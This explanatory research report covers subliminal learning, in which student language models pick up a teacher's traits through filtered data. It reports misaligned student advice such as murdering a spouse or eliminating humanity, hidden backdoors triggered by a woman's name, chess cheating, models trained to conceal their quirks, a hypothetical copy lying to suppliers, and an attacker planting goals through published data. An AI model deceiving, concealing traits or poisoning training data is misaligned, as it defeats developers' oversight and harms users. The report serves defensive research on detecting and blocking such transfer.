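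Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that a student model trained on numbers written by a teacher model named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student trained by a neutral teacher. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

### Misalignment that survives filtering

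Misalignment passed to students in the same way. The researchers took number sequences from a misaligned teacher and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Students trained on the rest still became more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers.

In a more realistic test, a misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and Cloud and colleagues kept only the examples with correct answers and reasoning that looked aligned. A student trained on these examples still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. A careful developer might filter a copy's logs similarly, keeping only work that passed checks.

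Some of the misaligned answers were extreme. Live Science's article *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* takes its title from a student's advice to a user who was fed up with her husband. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, a student proposed eliminating humanity to end suffering.

### Whether the numbers had a meaning

Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects the filtering left in some meaningful references to the traits. Her suspicion has some basis, since Anna Sztyber-Betley, one of the researchers, noticed that the owl-loving model often wrote the number 121, and figure 121 in *Birds of America* shows a snowy owl. The eagle-loving model wrote 747, which is also the name of a Boeing aircraft.

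But associations like these probably don't explain most of the effect. Language models couldn't reliably find the traits in the data when Cloud and colleagues asked them to. The researchers also read many examples and found no signs of the traits. Cloud told Scientific American that even the model that had written the numbers did no better than chance at matching them to traits.

The researchers also placed the data in a model's context instead of training the model on it. This didn't reliably bring out the trait. If the numbers had worked as a kind of code for owls, reading them should have been enough for a model to respond.

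Across different models, transfer depended on how the teacher and student were related. This is even harder to explain by meaning, because many models have presumably learned about *Birds of America*, and a hint based on the book should work on all of them.

| Teacher and student | Relationship | Did the trait pass reliably? |
|---|---|---|
| Both GPT-4.1 nano | Same model | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5 | Models from different companies | No |
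| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, in mixed pairs | Same product family, different base models | No |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o | Probably trained from the same checkpoint | Yes |

In an online discussion, Cloud and colleagues note that the three GPT-4.1 models divide text into tokens in the same way, so differences in how they split up the numbers can't explain why traits failed to pass between them. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which shows that a new product name doesn't guarantee a new starting point. A developer's spring master and its replacement might still be close enough for hidden traits to pass between them.

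### Why a shared starting point helps

Each weight in a network affects many outputs, so a change that makes a student resemble its teacher in one respect can also make it resemble the teacher in others. Cloud and colleagues proved a limited version of this for a student and teacher that start with the same weights.

1. Training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d, which is a list with one number for each weight. The student still has the starting weights.
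2. Let J be the matrix that gives the sensitivity of each output to each weight, on the prompts the developer uses for distillation. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J d.
3. The student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference. This changes its weights by η J^T J d, where η is the learning rate, a small positive number, and J^T is J with its rows and columns swapped.
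4. To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, take its inner product with d, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results:

d · (η J^T J d) = η (J d) · (J d) = η ‖J d‖² ≥ 0

The result is a squared length times a positive number, so it can't be negative. On any prompts, the student's step therefore goes partly in the teacher's direction, unless the teacher's training made no difference to its outputs on those prompts. In that case J d is zero and the student doesn't move.

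Suppose a model has only two weights, and the teacher's training changed them by d = (−0.1, 0.3). The developer distills using one output, whose sensitivities to the two weights are J = (2, 1). The teacher's output then differs from the student's by 2 × (−0.1) + 1 × 0.3 = 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student's step is 0.1 × 0.1 × (2, 1) = (0.02, 0.01). The student's first weight rises, although the teacher's fell. But the step's inner product with d is −0.002 + 0.003 = 0.001, which is positive, so the step as a whole goes slightly in the teacher's direction.

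The argument about weights also applies to traits. Suppose the teacher got its trait from one small training step on the sentence "My favourite animal is the owl." Then d is the direction that raises the probability of that sentence fastest, and any small step with a positive inner product with d raises it too. In the example, the inner product of d with itself is 0.1, so the student's step raises the sentence's log-probability 1% as much as the teacher's training did (0.001/0.1). The trait can pass even if the prompts don't mention owls, though the prompts affect how much of it passes.

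This argument fails if the student starts from different weights. Its outputs then differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to d, and a step that reduces the whole difference could move the student in either direction along d. The argument also fits the result with data in context, because reading numbers doesn't change a model's weights.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees little. A commenter in the online discussion objected that it allows the student to take a step almost at right angles to the teacher's change, which would transfer almost nothing. One of the researchers replied that ruling out a step in the opposite direction was still informative, but agreed that the theorem alone wouldn't have led them to predict their results.

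The theorem also assumes that the student learns from the teacher's exact probabilities, with nothing filtered out, but in the language-model experiments the students learned from filtered samples of text. The owl teacher doesn't fit the theorem neatly either, because it got its trait from an instruction and had exactly the same weights as the student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that in such teachers the instruction acts much like a fixed shift in the model's internal activity, and that the student's training reproduces this shift.

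The theorem's biggest gap is long training runs, because it covers one small step from the shared starting point. As the student trains, its weights and J change, so later steps may not go in the teacher's direction. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) points out that once the teacher has moved far from the starting point, many different changes to the weights can produce similar outputs. A student could then match the teacher's outputs closely without acquiring its hidden trait.

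*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives the one-step result differently and extends the analysis to many steps. Part of the student's movement keeps the guaranteed direction, but the teacher's training on other examples adds effects without that guarantee. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the trait passes over a long run.

### Learning to read digits from noise

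Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a small network that classifies images of handwritten digits. Hinton and colleagues had earlier shown that a student could learn to recognize the digit 3 without seeing one, by imitating a teacher's outputs for the other digits. Cloud and colleagues trained a student that saw no digits at all.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment 100 times. Their network had 13 outputs, ten for the digits 0 to 9 and three that didn't stand for anything. The teacher trained on 50,000 images of digits, using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same random weights and trained only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on 60,000 images of random noise.

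Kitkana and Arora then tested the student on real digits. It got 55% right on average, with individual runs between 26% and 76%, while guessing would get about 10%. The student could learn to recognize digits because all 13 outputs depend on the same inner layers. Training on digits had changed those layers in the teacher, which also changed its three meaningless outputs. Learning to match those outputs changed the student's own layers in a similar way.

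This experiment is small enough to check what happens after the first step. Kitkana and Arora compared the direction of each update with the direction that would have improved digit recognition. The two agreed on 78% of steps, but only slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Over roughly 300 steps, this slight agreement accounted for most of what the student learned about digits. When the researchers removed the part of each update that helped with digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the three meaningless outputs just as well.

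So in this network, the theorem's one-step effect continues through a full training run. Kitkana and Arora caution that other settings may differ. Li, Ying and colleagues confirmed that the student must share the teacher's starting weights, and found that noise works better than structured images because it affects more of the network.

A developer would normally distill a teacher's ordinary work, which may reveal much less of the teacher. Zhang and Chen tested this by training a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then training a student to imitate only the teacher's answers about handwritten digits. A small, simple student network made the same mistake about 41% as often as its teacher, and wider networks of that kind passed on less. Two convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition, passed on almost nothing. In the theorem's terms, the change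 that caused the confusion barely affected those networks' answers about digits.

Using the noise images and meaningless outputs again, they also varied how far the teacher had moved from the shared starting point. As the teacher moved further, the student improved up to a point and then got worse. A copy that has trained for six months might have moved too far to pass on its hidden traits well. That would not help the developer much, because specialists that have moved far from the student are also poor at passing on their skills.

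### The limits of the evidence

Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that favourite animals and trees are simple traits, and they say more research is needed on how complex traits could pass. They also say the mechanism is still unclear. Sztyber-Betley calls the effect weak and notes that not every paragraph written by an AI contains a hidden message.

Cloud and colleagues couldn't transmit some traits, such as a tendency to seek wealth. With the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, they could transmit preferences only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues later transmitted preferences for several more animals, including eagles and wolves, to the same model by using LoRA adapters with more trainable weights. Tests on Qwen also detected the preferences better when the question about animals began with a few numbers, as the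 training examples had. A developer could therefore miss a trait by testing only with prompts unlike the training data.

The owl result may also partly reflect training that made the word "owl" more likely, rather than a change in preference. A reader who repeated the experiment found that the student named owls more often as its favourite animal, but also as its least favourite (1.05% of the time, compared with less than 0.0005% for the original model). A change in word frequency can't easily explain the misalignment results, though, because no single word would make a model recommend murder in one answer and human extinction in another.

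The effect also depends heavily on the training method. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that it is typically absent when training can change all of a model's weights freely, and often strong when training uses low-rank adapters such as LoRA.

### Copies share the starting point

Cloud and colleagues' experiments may be artificial, but a developer distilling its own copies into their master would recreate the central condition exactly, because every copy started with the master's weights. A developer imitating a competitor's model would usually have some protection because the two models had different origins, but one learning from its own copies has none. It also can't easily give up the common origin, because that makes merging specialists more stable.

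The hospitals' copy could therefore affect the master through work unrelated to suppliers. A reviewer who can delete an invented offer from a transcript may find nothing to remove from a spreadsheet formula. Nobody has shown that a habit of lying in negotiations passes through spreadsheets, and a trait that depends so much on the situation might not. But the results on filtered mathematics reasoning give the developer a reason to check both the contents of training data and which copy produced it. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* recommends that safety evaluations examine where models and their training data came from.

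Keeping a copy's weights frozen doesn't remove the risk if the developer later trains the master on its output. In context distillation, the teacher has a copy's notes in its context, much as the owl teacher had its instruction. If the notes encourage dishonesty and no reviewer catches it, the master might learn some of that dishonesty even from answers about other subjects.

On-policy distillation may be closer to the theorem's setting than the owl experiment was, because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. Deleting suspicious sentences wouldn't remove any trace of the trait in those probabilities.

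By contrast, a developer avoids this problem by keeping the notes as text for the model to read instead of training on them. The data didn't reliably transmit the trait when a model only read it, so a fresh copy should be able to use an old copy's number tables without picking up its hidden traits. The content of the notes can still pass on drift, as it did when agents loosened their own rules, but people can look for that by reading them.

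Hidden transfer is also a poor way to pass on experience. When asked, Cloud and colleagues guessed that a student couldn't learn a long made-up number from unrelated data. If they are right, the master wouldn't find out about LEDGER7 by imitating the bank copy's answers on other subjects, but it might become a little more like the bank copy in temperament. Distilling on prompts unrelated to a copy's job would then risk drift for little benefit.

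Learning from many copies at once could reduce some of this risk. If the master takes a small step to imitate a thousand copies on the same prompts, the theorem's d becomes the average of the copies' changes. If the copies' drifts were equally large and unrelated, the average would be about 3% as large as one copy's drift, since 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.032. But averaging would not shrink any drift that all the copies shared, just as it doesn't when a developer averages their weights.

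The problem could also build up over time, because each new master is the shared starting point for the next thousand copies. Cloud and colleagues warn that a model misaligned at any stage of development could pass its misalignment on to later versions through the data it generates, even if the developer removes the obvious signs. A small change might be hard to detect in one update and matter only after several.

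Someone could also exploit the effect deliberately. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for *Nature*, told Live Science that an attacker could give a model a malicious hidden goal and publish useful training data written by that model. If someone fine-tuned the same base model on that data, their copy might then acquire the goal. Developers whose master is publicly available are especially at risk, since the attacker needs a model with the same starting point. Hollinsworth thinks accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies.

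## Which traits transfer, and under which training methods

The students in the first experiments picked up a simple trait, a favourite animal, by fine-tuning on a teacher's text. The hospitals' copy may have a more complicated trait, such as lying only to suppliers, and the developer would probably pass on the copy's skills by distilling its token probabilities. Several experiments from 2026 test more complicated traits and other training methods, and help explain how the transfer works.

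### A fixed shift in the model's activity

As a language model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations can change how the model behaves, for example by making it talk like a pirate.

Blank and colleagues argue that subliminal learning happens mainly because the student learns its teacher's steering vector. They told Qwen2.5-7B to love cats, trained a student on its number sequences, and calculated two averages over the number prompts:

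teacher's vector = average of (activations with the cat instruction − activations with a neutral instruction)

student's vector = average of (student's activations − original model's activations), both with a neutral instruction

The two vectors became more similar in direction as the student trained. To check that the vector caused the transfer, Blank and colleagues removed it from the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote its numbers. The teacher still had the cat instruction, but the student picked up almost none of the preference from the numbers. Undoing the student's own shift after training removed more than half of its preference, so the vector explains much of the effect but not all.

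This account explains how a student can learn to prefer cats by training on numbers. The vector affects everything the teacher writes. It makes "cat" a more likely answer to some questions, and it also slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks, for reasons unrelated to cats. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but leaves the changed numbers. A student can predict those numbers better by learning the same vector, which also makes it prefer cats. The effect on numbers depends on the teacher's particular weights, so other models shouldn't pick up the preference. In a test, a student that shared the teacher's weights named cats 68% of the time, up from 2%. In Qwen2.5 models of four other sizes, the rate changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points.

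Under this account, adding a trait's vector to the original model may also predict whether the trait will transfer. Blank and colleagues tested vectors for 16 animals. The vectors for four of them (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) had no effect, and preferences for those four also failed to transfer. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a similar test on a much smaller model added almost no predictive power once they knew how strong the teacher's preference was. *Measuring Subliminal Trait Transfer with Confusion Matrices*, an online research post, concludes that there is still no reliable way to predict which traits a training process will pass on.

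### Small pushes that add up

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, start from the training data instead. For a teacher's response r to a prompt p, they define a preference gap:

gap = ln P(r given the trait instruction and p) − average of ln P(r given a neutral instruction and p)

If a number sequence has a probability of 0.0011 with the owl instruction and 0.0010 without it, the log-probability gap is ln 1.1, or about 0.095. Some of the teacher's responses have negative gaps, but the average can't be negative because it equals the KL divergence between the teacher's output with and without the instruction. The data as a whole therefore leans toward the trait.

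A response's gap was only weakly correlated (0.05 to 0.27) with how far that one example moved the student toward the trait. Liu and colleagues then sorted the responses into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each. After 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and its student's movement toward the trait was between 0.77 and 0.85. Ten students is a small sample, but the difference makes sense because consistent pushes add up while random ones partly cancel. Suppose each step pushes the student 0.1 units toward the trait and also moves it about 1 unit toward or away from the trait at random, independently of the other steps. After 400 steps, the consistent pushes add up to 40 units and the random movements to about √400 = 20.

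This account extends the previous section's theorem to longer training, but it doesn't guarantee that a trait will transfer to the student. The student moves toward the trait if the accumulated pushes exceed everything else that moves it, and researchers have to measure whether they do in each case. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama models on data from a malicious teacher, students given high-gap data behaved about the same as students given low-gap data.

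### Adapters and full fine-tuning

Blank and colleagues found the effect only in students trained with LoRA adapters. When training could change all the weights, students in three model families showed no more preference for the animal than the original models did. Nief and colleagues also found no effect under full fine-tuning, and the effect was stronger with medium-sized adapters than with very small or very large ones. This may be because an adapter can fit the numbers in only a few ways, so training produces a general shift, while full fine-tuning can make changes that affect only number sequences.

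The theorem makes no such distinction between training some weights and training all of them. But it allows a step that hardly moves toward the trait, and it assumes plain gradient descent. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which scales each weight's step separately and can break the guarantee. In the previous section's two-weight example, the teacher had moved by (−0.1, 0.3), and the student's step of (0.02, 0.01) went slightly in the teacher's direction. If Adam doubled only the first weight's step, the inner product would be −0.004 + 0.003 = −0.001, and the student would move slightly away.

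In practice, Blank and colleagues found the reverse. Their students picked up the trait with Adam but not with plain gradient descent, where a few weights with very large gradients dominated the training. Tang and colleagues got transfer with both methods in a small model, but plain gradient descent needed a learning rate several hundred times higher.

Full fine-tuning may simply need more data to transfer a trait. *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank* (Feng, 2026) used the same Qwen model, chose the best learning rate for each adapter size, and generated up to a million sequences of numbers. Small adapters picked up the trait from 10,000 sequences, while full fine-tuning didn't pick it up at 10,000 but did at a million. Variety mattered more than repetition, since 40 passes through 10,000 sequences worked less well than two passes through 25,800. Full fine-tuning may therefore protect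 a developer in a small training run, but probably not in a large one.

Some of these experiments may also have missed traits that were present. In one of Feng's runs, the student almost never named cats for the first thousand steps, although the probability it gave to "cat" was rising throughout. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, using Qwen's standard opening instruction. The student named wolves 50% of the time with that instruction and 13% without it, compared with 9% for the original model.

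### Skills, triggers and cheating

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for traits that a simple instruction can't produce. They created a tiny neural network, with 420 random weights, that turns four whole numbers into four others. No language model could have seen this network before, so a student could learn about it only from the teacher.

1. They fine-tuned a teacher, based on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 50,000 examples of the network's inputs and outputs.
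2. The teacher continued 250,000 short lists of words and answered 10,000 general instructions.
3. They removed every example that contained a digit or a word from the original task.
4. They trained a student to match the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position, leaving out tokens that the filter would have removed.
5. They asked the student to predict the network's outputs for new inputs.

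They scored the predictions by the share of the variation in the outputs that they explained:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average output)

The teacher scored 0.92 and the student 0.38. The best linear formula scored 0.27, so the student had learned something about the network that a linear formula couldn't capture. It had also learned to answer with four whole numbers, which the original model did only 0.1% of the time. The effect was similar but weaker with two other random networks. A student trained only on the teacher's text, not on the teacher's probabilities, learned the answer format but scored 0.00.

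The next table gives the results for three other traits.

| Teacher's trait | What the student trained on | Teacher | Student | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters accurately | 11,000 answers to general instructions | 95% | 60% | 27% (original model) |
| Answering in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | 90,000 number sequences | 96% | 24% | 0% (student, with a man's name or no name) |
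| Trying to cheat at computer chess | 100,000 number sequences | Nearly 100% | 58% | 11% (original model) |

The letter-counting student learned from text alone, so skills can sometimes pass without the teacher's probabilities. The figure for this student comes from adapters that changed only the model's attention layers, which is unusual in practice. With adapters on all the main layers, it reached 44%. The other two students learned from the teacher's probabilities. The French habit also passed through text alone, but this took 4.5 million number sequences, and the student answered in French at most 17% of the time.

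These skills don't fit the steering-vector account very well. Dubiński and colleagues trained a steering vector directly on the random network's outputs, and it scored 0.39, about the same as the student. When they changed the inputs to values halfway between whole numbers, the vector's score fell to 0.11, while the student's fell only to 0.29. So the student had learned something more general than a single vector added at one layer could reproduce.

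The French habit is a backdoor triggered by a woman's name. The student never saw a name or a French word in training, yet it also responded to women's names that weren't in the teacher's training data. This matters for the hospitals' copy, which lies in one kind of situation, because it shows that a trait that depends on the situation can pass through unrelated work, though it did so weakly here. The rate varied from 15% to 39% among three students. A developer that tested such a student without the trigger would find nothing wrong.

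### One channel for skills and traits

In these experiments, skills and unwanted traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. Both are changes in the teacher's weights or activity that slightly alter everything it writes, and the student's training doesn't distinguish between them. Methods that pass on skills better may therefore also pass on more of the teacher's other traits, as training on the teacher's probabilities did for the random network and the French habit.

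The channel is still an inefficient way to teach a skill. The student was trained on 260,000 examples and learned much less about the random network than the teacher had learned from 50,000 direct examples.

### Text, probabilities and scores

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, compared three ways of training a student model from a teacher: fine-tuning on the teacher's text; full-probability distillation, in which the student also matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible token; and on-policy distillation. They made each teacher misaligned by fine-tuning it on one kind of bad response, such as bad medical advice or bad sports critiques. Each student started from the same well-behaved model as its teacher and trained on harmless prompts, for the same number of steps under each method.

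The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B students gave misaligned answers afterwards. The original model did so 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%.

| Training method | General prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Full-probability distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

On general prompts, on-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than fine-tuning did, even though the student never trains on text the teacher wrote. Askin and colleagues also filtered out the student's misaligned answers before each update, which removed 15% to 20% of all its answers, but the student ended up just as misaligned. The teacher's scores can pass on the trait because a misaligned teacher scores words slightly differently, even in a harmless answer.

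The prompts also affect how much misalignment transfers. Students picked up much less misalignment from mathematics problems than from general prompts, even though they saw more than six times as many mathematics problems in each pass. Some still transferred when the text was the dataset's own correct solutions and the teacher supplied only its probabilities, and those students gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time.

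In another experiment, Askin and colleagues took the teacher and the text from different models. Students of a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring were misaligned 52.8% of the time when the text came from a model with the same fault, and 51.7% when it came from a model misaligned on sports summaries. With the sports-summary model as the teacher, the figures were 12.8% and 16.4%. They conclude that the teacher determines which behaviour transfers and the data affects how much of it does. If so, a developer should choose the copy that does the scoring at least as carefully as the text it scores.

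Misalignment also spread more easily to the same kind of task in a new subject than to a different task in the same subject. The hospitals' copy might therefore be more likely to make the master dishonest in a shipping firm's negotiations than in summaries of hospital records.

### Five thousand samples

Tang and colleagues studied on-policy distillation in small models that had only been trained to continue text. In their main experiments, they gave the teacher a favourite animal, such as bears, by fine-tuning it on about 8,000 documents that mentioned in passing how much people love that animal. The student continued excerpts from ordinary documents, and the teacher provided its probabilities for each next token. A filter excluded any continuation that mentioned an animal.

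After 5,024 samples, every student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than a matched student whose teacher had no favourite. The typical increase was 0.09 to 0.31, depending on the animal. It peaked at 0.16 to 0.43, after 20,000 to 60,000 samples.

Much of this transfer is visible in the token probabilities, though not in the text. The student learns from the probability of every token, including "bear", even when neither model writes it. In a related experiment that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, Tang and colleagues removed 43 animal names from the calculation. Transfer fell sharply, although some remained.

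This may also be why on-policy students didn't need to share their teacher's starting weights, since a raised probability for "bear" means the same thing in any model with the same tokens. The preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and in 13 of the 30 the teacher had more effect than one built from the student's own base model. These results are consistent with the theorem, which shows only that shared starting weights are enough for a small step in the teacher's direction. But a developer that distills another company's model this way has less protection against picking up its traits than the original experiments suggested.

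With number sequences, a shared starting point still mattered a lot. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any comparison student, typically by 35 percentage points. When they had different starting weights and were trained on their data in a different order, only 19% did, typically by less than one point.

The strength of a trait in a teacher also doesn't reliably predict how much of it the student will pick up. When the documents mentioned bears at the beginning instead of the end, the teacher's preference for bears was about as strong, but the student picked up far less of it. First-person documents produced a stronger preference in the teacher but a weaker one in the student. A developer therefore can't rank its copies by risk just by measuring how far each has drifted.

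### The risk in merging specialists

Consolidation resembles these experiments in several ways. The specialists and the student usually start from the same checkpoint, and the student learns on-policy from the specialists' probabilities. The amount of data can also be similar, since Chang and colleagues merged five specialists with 5,120 prompts each, about as many as Tang and colleagues' students needed to show a clear preference. Each specialist also scores prompts from its own field, where its bad habits are most likely to affect its scores.

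Other conditions are different, and most of the differences probably reduce the risk:

- **Strength of the trait.** Researchers gave their teachers strong traits on purpose. A copy that has drifted during six months of ordinary work would probably have a much milder one.
- **Other teachers.** The experiments used one teacher at a time. In a merger, the other specialists can pull the student back. Askin and colleagues found that well-behaved teachers restored misaligned students almost to the original model's level, with all three training methods. They suspect that the models' earlier safety training made this easier.
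- **Which weights change.** The on-policy students in both studies trained only adapters. A developer that trains all the master's weights might see less transfer, but the evidence for this comes from fine-tuning on text.

But the other teachers may not help much if one specialist dominates the training, as in Li and colleagues' merger, or if most of the copies have drifted in the same way.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of unwanted transfer in a real merger of many specialists. The companies report benchmark scores, and Dubiński and colleagues say they haven't established how much their results matter in production. The closest evidence may be a result from production training that Askin and colleagues cite. Models had learned to cheat for rewards, and removing the cheating episodes from the training data didn't remove the misalignment that followed.

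On this evidence, a specialist with a strong bad habit would probably pass some of it to the master, especially on tasks like the specialist's own. It is unknown whether the master would pick up mild drift from one copy among a thousand. A developer could begin to test this by giving one of five specialists a harmless trait, such as a favourite tree, and running the merger twice, once with the trait and once without. Chang and colleagues' distillation took 89 GPU-hours, so two runs at that scale would take fewer than 200, not counting the GPU-hours needed to train the specialists.

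## Detecting and blocking unwanted traits before the master is updated

The simplest way to screen the hospitals' copy is to ask it whether it misleads anyone, but a copy that lies to suppliers may also lie about that. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) suggest distilling the copy into a throwaway student model, using ordinary chat questions, and questioning the student instead. If the copy has a hidden trait, the student may learn it before learning to conceal it.

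They tested this with 14 versions of Llama-3.3-70B as teachers. Other researchers had given each one a secret quirk, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained it not to admit the quirk. The students started from the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B. When asked directly, the teachers admitted their quirks 22% of the time on average, and the students did so 65% of the time at their peak. An auditing model that didn't know the quirks read three random answers and identified at least the right topic in 78% of cases for the students and 38% for the teachers.

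Some students confessed less as training went on, probably because they were also learning to conceal, so a developer should question several checkpoints. False alarms were rare for most quirks. A student whose teacher had no quirk confessed to 12 of the 14 quirks at most 1.5% of the time. It confessed to the other two, which both resembled ordinary chatbot behaviour, 16.5% of the time.

The method suits a developer with a master, because the student should share the teacher's base model. A smaller Llama model with a different base confessed much less. The method also worked poorly on teachers that seemed to have lost the ability to describe their own quirks, and the hospitals' copy may have the same problem. If it started inventing offers because they brought better prices, it may have no general description of the habit to pass on, so a clean result would be weak evidence that the habit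 is absent.

### Why filtering by meaning fails

The developer should still delete the invented offers from the copy's records, since training on them would directly teach the master to lie. But a trait can also affect choices between equally harmless words. Suppose the master writes "about 40" and "roughly 40" equally often, while the copy writes "about 40" 52% of the time. No reviewer would object to either phrase. But over 10,000 examples, the copy would use "about" roughly 200 more times than expected, a difference of four standard deviations, which training can pick up.

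Prasanna and colleagues had a model flag every training example that displayed the teacher model's quirk. It flagged from about 0.01% to over 80% of the examples, depending on the quirk. Removing the flagged examples made no significant difference to how often the student models reported having the quirk. One quirk was to become peppier over a long conversation, which a single reply can't show. Students trained on single replies still reported that quirk more than 80% of the time.

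Filtering does no better when someone plants a trait on purpose. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 defences applied to the training data, some with full knowledge of what to look for. None reliably kept a hidden preference out of student models from several families, although audits after training sometimes caught it.

Filtering by probability can work better, at least when the developer already suspects a particular trait. Liu and colleagues sorted number sequences from a malicious Qwen teacher into six equal groups by preference gap, which measures how strongly a response leans toward a trait. Students trained on these groups, from the highest gap to the lowest, gave malicious answers 36%, 41%, 33%, 13%, 16% and 0% of the time. Only the last group was safe, so the developer would have to throw away five sixths of the data. The method also didn't separate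 good data from bad for Llama.

Developers can also use fewer distinct examples and repeat them more often. Prasanna and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed and found that this preserved most of the student's improvement in mathematics while greatly reducing the transfer of an animal preference. That fits Feng's finding that varied examples transmit a trait better than repeated ones. Inoculation prompting also worked, but it requires the developer to know what the trait is. It adds an instruction to the training examples telling the model to show the trait, then leaves the instruction out after training.

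### Putting the hidden trait into words

If no single example reveals the trait, the developer can look for an instruction that would explain all of them together. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, start from the case in which the teacher is the original model with an instruction, like the teacher that loved owls. For any candidate instruction s,

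average of −ln P(answer given s) = teacher's own unpredictability + KL(teacher ‖ original model given s)

The teacher's unpredictability doesn't depend on s, and the KL divergence is zero when s is the teacher's real instruction. The real instruction therefore makes the data as probable as possible. Searching every possible text is impractical, so their method, SALVE, approximates the answer:

1. It keeps the model's weights fixed and puts 128 artificial tokens where the instruction would go. It adjusts these tokens, which are lists of numbers, until the data is as probable as possible.
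2. It asks the model to repeat its instructions in words.
3. It builds the text one sentence at a time. In each round, the model proposes 16 continuations for each of four drafts, and SALVE keeps the four results that make the data most probable.

SALVE produced 20 texts from number sequences generated by teacher models that favored cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and 18 of the texts named the right animal. An earlier method that SALVE builds on was right in 7 of 20, and seven other methods never succeeded. SALVE works from the dataset, so a developer can use it before training the master. It even named the animal in data that hadn't changed a student model's preferences.

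SALVE was much less reliable when the teacher got its preference from a steering vector. In about a third of those runs, it found a text that named the animal but discarded it for one that fitted the data better. Results also varied on real preference data that researchers had selected to make students malicious or sycophantic. One recovered text described an entity that exists to spread misery, but another, from the sycophancy data, specified only a friendly and playful tone. On randomly selected data, SALVE nearly always returned generic text, so it seldom raised a false alarm.

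SALVE is therefore most reliable for context distillation, but in that case the developer can read the notes instead. A copy whose weights changed while it worked is more like the steered teachers, for which SALVE is less reliable.

### A teacher from a different base model

A developer could also avoid the shared starting point. Liu and colleagues trained students on number sequences from malicious teachers. A Qwen student with a Qwen teacher gave malicious answers 45.2% of the time, while Qwen students with Llama or Gemma teachers did so less than 0.5% of the time.

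Another model's data was harder for the student models to learn than data from their own base model. Their average training loss was 2.2 to 5.1 times as high, although they ended up predicting at least 96% of the tokens correctly. Results from number sequences are weak evidence of how well a difficult skill would transfer. Merging specialist models is also less stable when they don't share a common origin.

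The protection is also incomplete, since preferences passed between different models in Tang and colleagues' on-policy experiments. To get a teacher with a different origin, the developer would have to train another model to do the copies' jobs, perhaps using the copies' checked notes, and would lose anything the copies had learned that wasn't in those notes.

### Holding the student close to the master

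During training, the developer can penalize the student for moving away from the tested master. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, do this with a method they call liminal training. It minimizes

loss = ordinary fine-tuning loss + λ × KL(original model ‖ student)

The weight λ is 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then falls linearly to 0 over the other two. The student therefore has to stay close to the original model at first and can move further from it later. The developer doesn't need to know which trait to block.

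The researchers tested five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Teacher models with a favourite animal wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers removed wrong answers and mentions of the animal. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of naming the animal by an average of 3.32 percentage points, while liminal training raised it by 0.85. The average gain in mathematics was only slightly smaller with liminal training, at 22.2 points instead of 23.0. But results varied between models. Llama-3-8B lost 7.3 points of its mathematics gain, and Gemma-3-4B's preference for the animal still rose by 4.14 points, compared with 13.32 under ordinary fine-tuning.

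The method also blocked a visible habit, answering in French. A teacher solved the problems in French, and the researchers then questioned its student in English. Averaged over training, the student answered in French 74.6% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 5.5% with liminal training, the same as the original model. With liminal training, its mathematics score rose from 29.3% to 51.8%, about three quarters of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning, which reached 59.1%. Applying the penalty only in the last pass worked badly. The student still answered in French 39.1% of the time, and its mathematics score was 42.0%.

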